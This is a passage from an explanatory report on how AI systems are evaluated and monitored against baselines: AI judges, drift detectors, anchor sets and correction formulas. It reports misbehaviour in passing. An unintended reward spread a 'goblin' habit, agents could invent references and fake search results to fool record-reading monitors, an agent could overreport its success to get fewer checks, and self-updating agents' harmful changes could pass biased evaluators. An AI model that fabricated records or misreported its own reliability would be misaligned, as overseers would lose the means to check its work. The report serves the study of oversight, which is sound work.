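| Roche, test II | +133.5% | +27.5% | +4.4% |
| Ramco | +203.5% | −13.8% | +4.2% |
| Beckman, Access 2 (in target) | +6.8% | −5.3% | +0.3% |
| Beckman, DxI 800 (in target) | −2.1% | −9.3% | +0.2% |
| Siemens, BN ProSpec (in target) | −4.3% | +14.6% | −0.2% |
| Gap between highest and lowest (percentage points) | 207.8 | 55.7 | 4.6 |

The original results fall into two groups of three, and the target is the average of one group, so that group was bound to look accurate. If Lyle and colleagues had used the average of the two Roche tests instead, the Beckman results would have looked more than 50% too low. Two of the three procedures in the target come from Beckman, so an error common to Beckman's tests would enter the average twice.

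The WHO material gave the researchers a basis independent of the six procedures for choosing one group over the other, but it has its own limitations. Its protein was grown in insect cells and is 20 amino acids shorter than the human version. The material passed the study's test of commutability for all six procedures, but recalibrating with it left a gap of 55.7 percentage points. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the tests' antibodies may respond differently to the two versions of the protein.

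The small gap in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same three procedures to assign values to the serum pools. They adjusted each procedure to match the target on the pools, and it then also matched on the donors' samples. This shows that the adjustment works for samples it wasn't based on, but not that the target is right. The researchers only calculated the adjustment's effect, and they say it still has to be confirmed by experiment. Even then, a common calibrator can't correct the wide variation between donors in the Ramco test's differences from the target, which had a standard deviation of 16.8%.

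Agreement of this kind could still help patients. At present, a doctor can't apply one threshold for iron deficiency to results from different manufacturers' tests. If every laboratory used the same scale, which read 10% too high, and researchers used it to set the threshold, the threshold would also be 10% too high. Doctors would then diagnose the same patients as with an accurate scale. The error would start to matter if a laboratory later corrected its results but its doctors kept using the old threshold.

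## How deployed AI systems come to be judged against themselves

The laboratories that compared tests for soluble transferrin receptor had a World Health Organization reference material to start from. A company that runs an AI system often has no such reference, because working out the correct answers takes time and money. It usually has last month's figures, the previous version's answers, scores from another AI model and the opinions of its own staff. But the system under test, or a similar model, may have influenced any of these.

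### Monitors that compare live data with a baseline

Companies monitor AI systems with the same control charts that factories and medical laboratories use. In *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to collect data from a system's first period of live use, work out each metric's normal range, and then use control charts and other statistical tests to look for departures from that range. It adds that normal performance "may vary from your release criteria thresholds", which are the targets the system had to meet before launch.

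Suppose a company requires a system to answer 95% of test questions correctly before launch, but the system then answers only 88% of real customers' questions correctly. A baseline taken from its work with those customers includes the shortfall, like the centre line on the glucose analyser's chart. The company may not know about the shortfall, because it would need the correct answers to customers' questions to calculate the 88%. It can monitor the system for years using measures that don't require correct answers, such as the length of replies.

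This advice is reasonable for its purpose, which is detecting drift. AWS also lists a service that sends some of a system's predictions to human reviewers, who can find an error that was there from launch if they look up the correct answers.

### An instrument that measures only change

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately uses the fact that a constant bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. A model's "disposition" is its stable tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) can change it unintentionally.

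Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines options that would give it more resources or access than its task needs. Each question has six wordings. A separate AI model labels every reply as aligned or not. "Drift" is the difference in the share of aligned replies between two versions of the model under test.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Some copies were trained only on correct advice, and others on increasing shares of subtly harmful advice. The model can reason step by step before it answers, but users can switch this off. The table shows the drift in percentage points from the copy trained only on correct advice.

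| Harmful share of the training answers | Drift with reasoning on | Drift with reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A company that tested the 75% copy only with its reasoning on would have found nothing wrong, but the model would behave much worse if the company later switched the reasoning off to save money.

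Kaplan also had each version answer every question twice to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. The two sets of self-interest replies differed by 0.6 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. In the comparisons Kaplan used to illustrate the instrument's precision, the smallest drift in self-interest that the instrument could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 points.

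Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model under test, because its biases cancel as long as they stay the same. This is only partly true of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Let t be the true share of aligned replies, s the share of aligned replies that the judge accepts, and f the share of misaligned replies that it wrongly accepts. The judge's reading is

t × s + (1 − t) × f

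and the difference between two versions is

(t₂ − t₁) × (s − f)

Comparing the two versions cancels the bias they share, but the measured difference is still the real one multiplied by s − f, the judge's acceptance rate for aligned replies minus its rate for misaligned ones. If a judge accepts 95% of aligned replies and 25% of misaligned ones, a real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 7, which is in the right direction but too small. In a side test on medical advice, Kaplan's judge recognised only 77% of the answers known to be harmful, so he treats the harm rates from that test as underestimates.

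The cancellation also requires s and f to be the same for both versions. Putting every question to one version twice can't test this, since both sets of replies come from the same model. If fine-tuning makes replies sound more confident and the judge favours confident replies, its bias will differ between the versions. Kaplan has better evidence. With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily with the harmful share, and scores from a second judge, built by a different developer, showed much the same pattern. The check against human judgement is limited, since Kaplan labelled only 20 replies himself and an AI assistant labelled 60.

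This kind of instrument also can't show whether the starting point was acceptable. With reasoning off, the copy trained only on correct advice had a refusal rate for harmful requests 31 points lower than the original model's. Kaplan's main comparisons use that copy as the baseline, so they don't include this drop. He noticed it because he had also tested the original.

### Tests that use the previous version's answers

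Programmers often save a program's output and check that the next version produces the same thing. This works well if the saved output is correct and the new version is supposed to match it. When a company does this with an AI system, some of the saved answers are probably wrong, and the test treats them as right.

Suppose an old version answered 850 of 1,000 saved questions correctly, and a new version gives a different answer to 100 of them. The new version scores 90% whichever answers changed:

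| What the 100 changed answers did | Score against saved answers | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected 80 errors and introduced 20 | 90% | 91% |
| Replaced 100 errors with other errors | 90% | 85% |
| Corrected 20 errors and introduced 80 | 90% | 79% |

A version that scored 100% would have kept all 150 old errors, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason not to correct them.

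A language model's answers vary between attempts, so an unchanged model can fail such a test. Kaplan cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when they repeated a question. A company needs to know this rate for its own system before it attributes a few mismatches to a new version.

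Old scores can cause the same problem as old answers. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built a program that repeatedly edits AI agents, has an AI evaluator score them and concentrates on the most promising. It occasionally replaces the evaluator, but only with one that does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. When the researchers kept the old evaluator's scores, the new evaluator barely changed the ranking, so they now delete those scores at each replacement and rescore some of the agents.

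### AI judges and panels of judges

When a task has no simple test of correctness, developers often ask an AI model to score the work. The score can depend heavily on the model they choose. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers assess scientific papers from the same AI writer, and the reviewers accepted 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of them.

The researchers also found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. They describe such leniency as a known failure of AI reviewers, though this ratio alone doesn't prove bias, because the two groups of papers may have differed in quality. To correct the leniency, they rewarded new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, while still requiring them to do well on the examples with known answers.

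A common remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn that judges may share training data, writing preferences and safety rules, so a panel's members can all agree for the same wrong reason. Their proposed method, SCUR, estimates how risky each of a panel's verdicts is without using correct answers.

SCUR borrows from gauge R&R, the method that separates differences among shafts from differences among the people who measure them. Here the "shaft" is a pair of answers, A and B, and each judge gives a probability p that A is better. Ba and colleagues model the log-odds of this probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), as

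a × q + b + δ + κ + random error

where q is the panel's common preference for A on this item, a is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and b is the judge's own leaning towards A. The other two terms describe what happens when someone changes the conditions, for example by showing B first: δ is the effect on all the judges, and κ is the extra effect on one of them.

Suppose every judge overrates A by an amount h because A is longer. The first term becomes a × (q + h), and the model treats q + h as the panel's preference. Ba and colleagues describe q as the panel's consensus, not as the correct answer.

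The method then looks for three warning signs. The panel's overall preference may be weak, individual judges may be unsure or disagree with what the rest of the panel would predict, or the preferences may change with the conditions. Each sign gets a percentile, z, between 0 and 1, that compares the item with others, and the risk score combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

For percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, the risk is 0.794. (Two of the five benchmarks in the study had no data on changed conditions, so their scores use only the first two signs.)

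Ba and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks that have reference answers. They ranked the panel's verdicts by risk and counted the errors in the safer half. The last column shows the errors when they ranked the verdicts by a simpler measure, how close the panel's average probability was to 50%.

| Benchmark | Error rate, all verdicts | Safer half by SCUR | Safer half by simpler measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
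| Chatbot-Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Average | 26.9% | 14.7% | 17.4% |

Given a randomly chosen wrong verdict and a randomly chosen correct one, SCUR assigns the higher risk to the wrong one about 70% of the time on average (an AUROC of 0.702), compared with 67% for the simpler measure (0.673) and 50% for a coin toss. The gain is modest, and the figures for the last two benchmarks are rough because those tests used only 83 and 40 items.

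SCUR can find some errors that can't be detected from the votes alone. Even when every judge voted the same way, it ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a correct one 69% of the time. In one Chatbot-Arena case, all 17 judges chose the answer that the human rater had not preferred, but their probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the order exposed the problem, just as changing the glass exposed the weakness of mercury thermometers. Swapping wouldn't expose a shared preference for long answers, because it doesn't change their length.

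In the table, 6.2% of the verdicts in the safer half are wrong for MMLU and 23.8% for LLMBar, and calculating these error rates required the reference answers. A company that uses SCUR on its own data without reference answers would know which verdicts to check first, but not how many of the rest are wrong.

### Goblins in the training data

An AI system can also shape the material that later versions learn from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how this happened with a harmless habit. It reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

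OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. During training, the model had received a score, called a reward, for answers in a suitably playful style. The company compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

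The model therefore learned to mention goblins more often. Training can also reuse a model's own answers as examples to imitate, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality, and mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

In a post, astral100 says that a previous version of the model scored the Nerdy answers. That would make this a case of a model trained by its predecessor, but OpenAI doesn't say what did the scoring. OpenAI does document a reward that unintentionally favored certain outputs, followed by the reuse of the model's outputs.

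That reward usually scored an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin. The problem was discovered because users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked colleagues to count them. Comparing the counts with those for earlier versions was enough to show the increase. Goblins are easy to notice, which helped. A slight tendency to give overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect because nobody would know which word to search for.

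OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it had the habit too.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can do more general damage. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained each new version of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. Versions whose training data included 10% of the original text predicted real text better than versions whose data included none. However, the first group also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

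### Outcomes that the system has changed

People often act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcome, so comparing a prediction with what happened later is not always an independent check. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a system that predicts which people will withdraw from social life.

A harmful response to the system's predictions can make it look more accurate than a helpful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system names 100 people and that 60 of them would withdraw if nobody did anything. Its predictions are then right 60% of the time. If a support service helps these people and only 30 withdraw, the system appears to be right 30% of the time. If the system instead steers them away from unfamiliar activities and 80 withdraw, that figure rises to 80%.

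Kim adds that a doctor's later assessment isn't independent if the doctor has already seen the system's prediction. This is the incorporation bias that affects studies of medical tests. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure the size of the effect in any real product. One way to measure it is to make some predictions without showing them to anyone or acting on them, which Kim recommends where it is ethical.

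### What developers and AI companies report about themselves

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them. A trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that the answers can be badly wrong. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers had thought AI was making them faster.

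These results apply to early 2025, and AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks done with AI took the original group 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Chance could explain either result, and METR also distrusts them for a more serious reason.

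Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made the problem worse.

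Such an experiment uses developers' work without AI as its reference, and that work becomes harder to obtain as AI spreads. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Until those produce results, much of the evidence comes from developers' own reports.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. March 2025 was in the middle of the first trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The two results are compatible because the survey covered different people and was about value instead of time. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

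A company's output is easier to count than its staff's impressions, but the count can mislead too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. But the count would also rise if an AI model used 200 lines for a job that once took 100. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

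Other estimates use AI models as judges. The research organisation Epoch AI had models estimate how long software engineers would have needed to produce the same work without AI. It warns that the estimates are noisy and that the result is an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI carries out, using its own models to do the rating. If the models consistently overrated AI's share by the same amount, the trend would still be usable, but switching to a different rating model could change the index even if the research stayed the same. People could detect either problem by comparing a sample of the ratings with records of who did what.

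Asking a model whether it has drifted is the weakest check. Kaplan rules it out because the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Checks that don't need correct answers take much less work, so people try to calculate accuracy from them. Garg and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is impossible without assumptions about how the data have changed.

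Suppose an AI system flags urgent customer messages. In January, staff check 1,000 messages and find that half are urgent. The system flagged 90% of the urgent messages and 30% of the others, so it was right about 450 + 350 = 800 messages, or 80%. In June, nobody checks, but the system flags only 360 messages in 1,000, down from 600.

One possibility is that a mark means the same as before. In January, 75% of the marked messages were urgent and 87.5% of the unmarked ones were not. If this still holds, the system was right about

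360 × 0.75 + 640 × 0.875 = 830

messages in June. Another possibility is that the system treats each kind of message as before, but fewer are urgent. If p is the share of urgent messages, then

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.36

so p is 10%. The system was then right about 90 of the 100 urgent messages and 630 of the other 900, or 720 in total.

The same June data therefore imply that accuracy rose from January's 80% to 83% under one assumption, or fell to 72% under the other, and they give no reason to prefer either assumption. Without any assumption, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The company might even have changed its definition of "urgent", which could change the correct answers while the messages looked exactly the same. Li and colleagues make this point about monitors that track only a system's inputs.

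So the claim is correct, but such estimates can still be useful. A company that knows its customers had fewer emergencies in June has a good reason to choose 72%. But that knowledge comes from outside the system's data, and both calculations also depended on the answers staff had checked in January.

### What a system's own record can establish

Li and colleagues make a similar claim about AI agents, which carry out long tasks and keep a record of what they read and did. Suppose two runs of an agent leave identical records, but the agent drifts from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

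Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper, which may have plausible authors, a title, a journal and a year but point to an article that doesn't exist. Readers can't tell from the paper alone whether the article exists and have to search the literature to check. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found such references in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026.

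The proof is sound, and it has the same form as the argument that no set of readings can reveal a scale's constant error. How much it matters depends on whether such pairs of runs can occur, and for some tasks they can't. If an agent has to write a program that compiles, for example, a monitor can check the result by compiling the program in the record. The proof also applies only to monitors that are right every time. One that is right 99% of the time may still exist, but its owner needs outside information to know its accuracy.

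The outside information can come from a library catalogue instead of a person. If an agent searches the catalogue itself, the result becomes part of its record. But an agent that invents references might also invent the search result, just as a company might alter a bank statement before giving it to an auditor. A monitor that queries the catalogue directly avoids this problem.

Li and colleagues go further and call human judgement an "ineliminable" requirement. This claim follows from their view that only people and institutions have the authority to set or change the goals of a system that serves people, not from the proof. A reader can accept the proof and reject that view, or the reverse.

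They also calculate how far apart outside checks can be. If each step of a task has at least a probability p of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then L steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least p^L. To keep this above a target τ, the number of steps between checks can be at most

L = ln τ / ln p

rounded down. With p at 0.95 and a target of 0.5, this gives 13 steps. If p is really 0.90, it gives 6. The agent's own count of its successful steps is a poor source for p, since an agent that fails to notice its mistakes will report a high figure and get fewer checks.

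## Calibrating AI evaluators with labelled samples and known cases

A company can estimate how often an AI judge is wrong by having people check a sample of the answers it judged, much as a technician checks an HbA1c analyser with a material of known value. The estimate applies only to answers like those in the sample, and only if the people judged them correctly.

### Correcting a judge's raw score

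Suppose a model judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Write q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity and θ for the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts q₁ of the correct answers and 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the share it accepts overall is

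p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

The quantity in the first brackets is Youden's J, which Youden, who also studied the errors in physical constants, proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. (It is also the factor s − f by which a judge shrinks the real difference between two versions of a model.) Solving for θ gives

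θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues have proposed it for AI judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 grades a model that is right 60% of the time. The judge accepts correct answers amounting to 54% of the total and wrong answers amounting to another 12%, so the raw score is 66%. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60, which is the true accuracy.

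Subtracting 6 points from every score would not work, because the judge's bias depends on how many answers are correct:

| True accuracy | Raw score | Bias (percentage points) | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 66% | +6 | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | −6 | 90% |

A 30-point improvement appears as only 18 points. The correction recovers the right figure in each row, but it also magnifies any random error in the raw score because it divides by J. A 1-point error becomes 1.7 points if J is 0.6 and 10 points if J is 0.1. The correction can also give an impossible result, such as an accuracy of −8% if this judge accepted only 25% of a model's answers.

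### When the judge's errors differ between models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every model saves a lot of labelling, but it works only if the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers.

Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.50. The raw score is now 74%. The old correction gives (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.73, so it removes hardly any of the error.

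The comparison between the models actually gets worse. They are equally accurate, but their raw scores differ by 8 points and their corrected scores by 13. Fiedler derives a formula for the error in the second model's corrected score:

error = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J

Here θ is the second model's true accuracy, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the differences in sensitivity and specificity (second model minus first), and J is the judge's value on the first model. In the example, Δq₁ is zero and Δq₀ is −0.20, so the error is 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.60, or 13 points.

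A medical reference material that lacks commutability causes the same problem, because an analyser responds to it differently than to patients' blood. In this comparison, which is this report's and not Fiedler's, the first model's answers correspond to the reference material and the second model's to the blood. Detecting the problem also takes a similar check, in which someone labels a sample of the second model's answers, and this uses up some of the saving.

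A judge's bias can also change with the subject. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people and two AI judges scored 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. One measure covered an agent's safety when taking irreversible actions. In the simplest set-up, the main human annotator's average on this measure was 0.98 for telecoms and 0.67 for retail, while the published ratios imply that GPT-4.1's averages were about 0.18 and 0.47. Multiplying by the factor that corrects GPT-4.1's retail average would raise its telecoms average only to 0.25.

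For user experience, the bias went the other way, with the judges' scores about twice the annotator's. GPT-5's scores were mostly close to GPT-4.1's, so comparing the two judges would have revealed little. The human scores may also have had faults, since some of the annotators' averages for recall are above 1, which should be impossible if recall is a share.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI judges' confidence did not test whether a correction fitted to one task works on another.

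Uncorrected differences in bias can easily look like real findings. With 1,000 answers from each of the two equally accurate models, the 8-point gap in raw scores is almost four standard errors, so an ordinary significance test would clearly favour one model. Collecting more answers would make this false result look stronger. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, therefore advises researchers never to run such tests on raw judge scores.

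Researchers often defend the practice by reporting that their judge agrees well with people. But in Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample of the answers under assessment, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate of the true accuracy is

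people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

where λ is a weight. Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 and find that 61% are correct, while the judge accepts 68% of those 200. The judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the large set. With λ at 1, the estimate is 61 + (66 − 68), or 59%.

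The judge's bias is in both of its averages, so it cancels. The same cancellation hides a faulty scale's error from its owner, but here it does no harm because the human labels supply the missing information about the true level.

A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the random error as small as possible. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, and a model that is right 60% of the time, the best λ is about 0.64. The table shows the standard error each method would have with the same 200 labels.

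| Method | λ | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's labels alone | 0 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| Full weight on the judge | 1 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 4.4 |

Without the judge, people would have to label about 320 answers to reduce the error to 2.7 points, about 120 more than with it. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J. In this example, the correction is worse than using the labels alone, so it makes sense only when the labels come from another model's answers.

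Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in this example reaches 0.39. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for any calculation.

### A test on biology and maths questions

Fiedler compared these methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models under test were Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4. Each judge saw a model's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could calculate each model's true accuracy.

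For biology, the labelled sample was a random third of the 717 questions. On the remaining questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the estimated difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
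| Rogan–Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as row 2 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The worse model had the higher raw scores, and correcting them with Qwen's labels made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The judges had accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 4 is from the same family as Gemma 3. The two judges' J values on Gemma 3's answers were only 0.09 and 0.18.

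PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but made it almost three times too large, and three of its four intervals miss the true value. Because the judges were so poor, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled sample to estimate Gemma 3's accuracy, and Gemma 3 seems to have done better on the questions in that sample than on the rest.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also have been fair criticism. A model can choose the right option after faulty reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then wrong according to the answer key.

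In maths, the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. J was higher, and the differences in J between the models were small enough to be due to chance. Even so, correcting with Qwen's labels put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treats a low J or a large difference as a warning, but does not treat good figures as proof that sharing labels is safe.

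### Anchor sets

A company that measured its judge's errors in January can't assume they are the same in June. The judge usually runs on another company's servers, and that company may replace the model or change its instructions without notice. If the scores then fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

An anchor set can help to separate the two explanations. It is a fixed collection of answers that people have labelled once and the current judge scores again at intervals. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combines an alarm on these scores with another on the product's scores:

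- If neither alarm goes off, the company has no evidence of a change.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, the company should blame the judge.
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within that number of answers, the company should blame the product.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the product alarm may respond first.

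The alarms also have to allow for repeated checking. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable to run once, but someone who repeats it after every new score will probably get a false alarm eventually. In Li's simulations, a common test repeated this way gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, even though the judge had not changed.

Li's anchor alarm in effect tracks the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores has moved from its starting value. The alarm goes off if the money reaches £100. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria and two directions of change make ten such gamblers, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often someone looks.

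Li tested the method on AI replies and on summaries that people had already rated. Each simulated run contained 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. The table shows how often the method correctly attributed the change to the judge.

| Change to the judge | Anchor set | AI replies | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different, more lenient model | 50 answers, one rescored for every 20 new ones | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
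| Different, more lenient model | 200 answers, one rescored for every 5 new ones | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 200 answers, one rescored for every 5 new ones | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

(Li's text gives 240 of 240 for the last figure, but the table of results shows 120 runs.)

The last row is the hardest test. The product alarm responds only to falling scores, so a stricter judge could set it off but a more lenient one could not. With a stricter judge, the method wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 10 runs when the waiting period was 300 answers, and in 29 when it was 50.

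The method is fairly slow and misses some real problems. With the larger anchor set, it typically took about 500 answers to detect the lenient judge on AI replies. When the product got worse, the method reported this in 41 of 60 runs for replies and 56 of 60 for summaries. If both the product and the judge have changed, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so a real decline can go unreported until someone recalibrates.

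The anchor alarm also uses the judge's starting gap as its baseline, so a judge that is 7 points too lenient on the first day and stays that way will never set it off. But the company can see the 7-point error in the starting gap because it has human labels for the anchors. A control chart based only on past readings would not reveal such an error.

Anchors become less useful as the product changes. If a new version writes in a style that the judge overrates, its scores will rise even though the scores on the old answers stay the same. Human labels can also go out of date, for example when a shop changes its refund policy, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

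### When the labels are wrong

Fresh labels do not help if the people or tests that supply them measure the wrong thing. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) discusses this problem for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. In the proposed procedure, an evaluator tests each new version on fresh tasks. A reference method, such as human review, then checks another sample to estimate how much the evaluator overrates that version. The agent keeps the change only if a worthwhile improvement remains after correcting for this overrating.

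Lonkar tested this with simulated scores, not a real agent. Harmful changes lowered performance by 0.10, but the evaluator overrated them by 0.25. Each simulated campaign tested ten changes. At least one harmful change passed in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns without the correction, and in none with it.

The result was very different in another simulation, where the reference sample was unrepresentative. The evaluator overrated the changes by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the reference sample. The corrected effect was −0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05, or +0.10, so harmful changes looked like improvements. At least one harmful change passed in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

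An invalid reference is harder to notice than an unrepresentative sample, which a company can replace. If human reviewers mark answers as correct because they sound confident, calibration will make the evaluator's scores reproduce that mistake, and a larger sample will make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. Lonkar recommends using automatic checks with a definite answer where possible, and otherwise reviewers who don't know which version produced the work.

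Calibration can also require many valid labels. Lonkar's formulas require 67,651 reference checks for the first change alone, and more for later ones, to confirm that a measure exceeds its required level by 0.10. These formulas are deliberately conservative, and other methods might need far fewer checks.

Agents that change often also raise the problem of the rolling baseline, because each version can be slightly worse than the last. Lonkar would compare each version's important abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. Any replacement for that earlier version has to pass its own test, and the permitted losses add up. Ten replacements, each allowed to lose 1 point, could therefore lose 10 points in total, plus whatever the rules allow the current version to lose. The loss could still be large, but the company would know the limit in advance.

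### Planted errors

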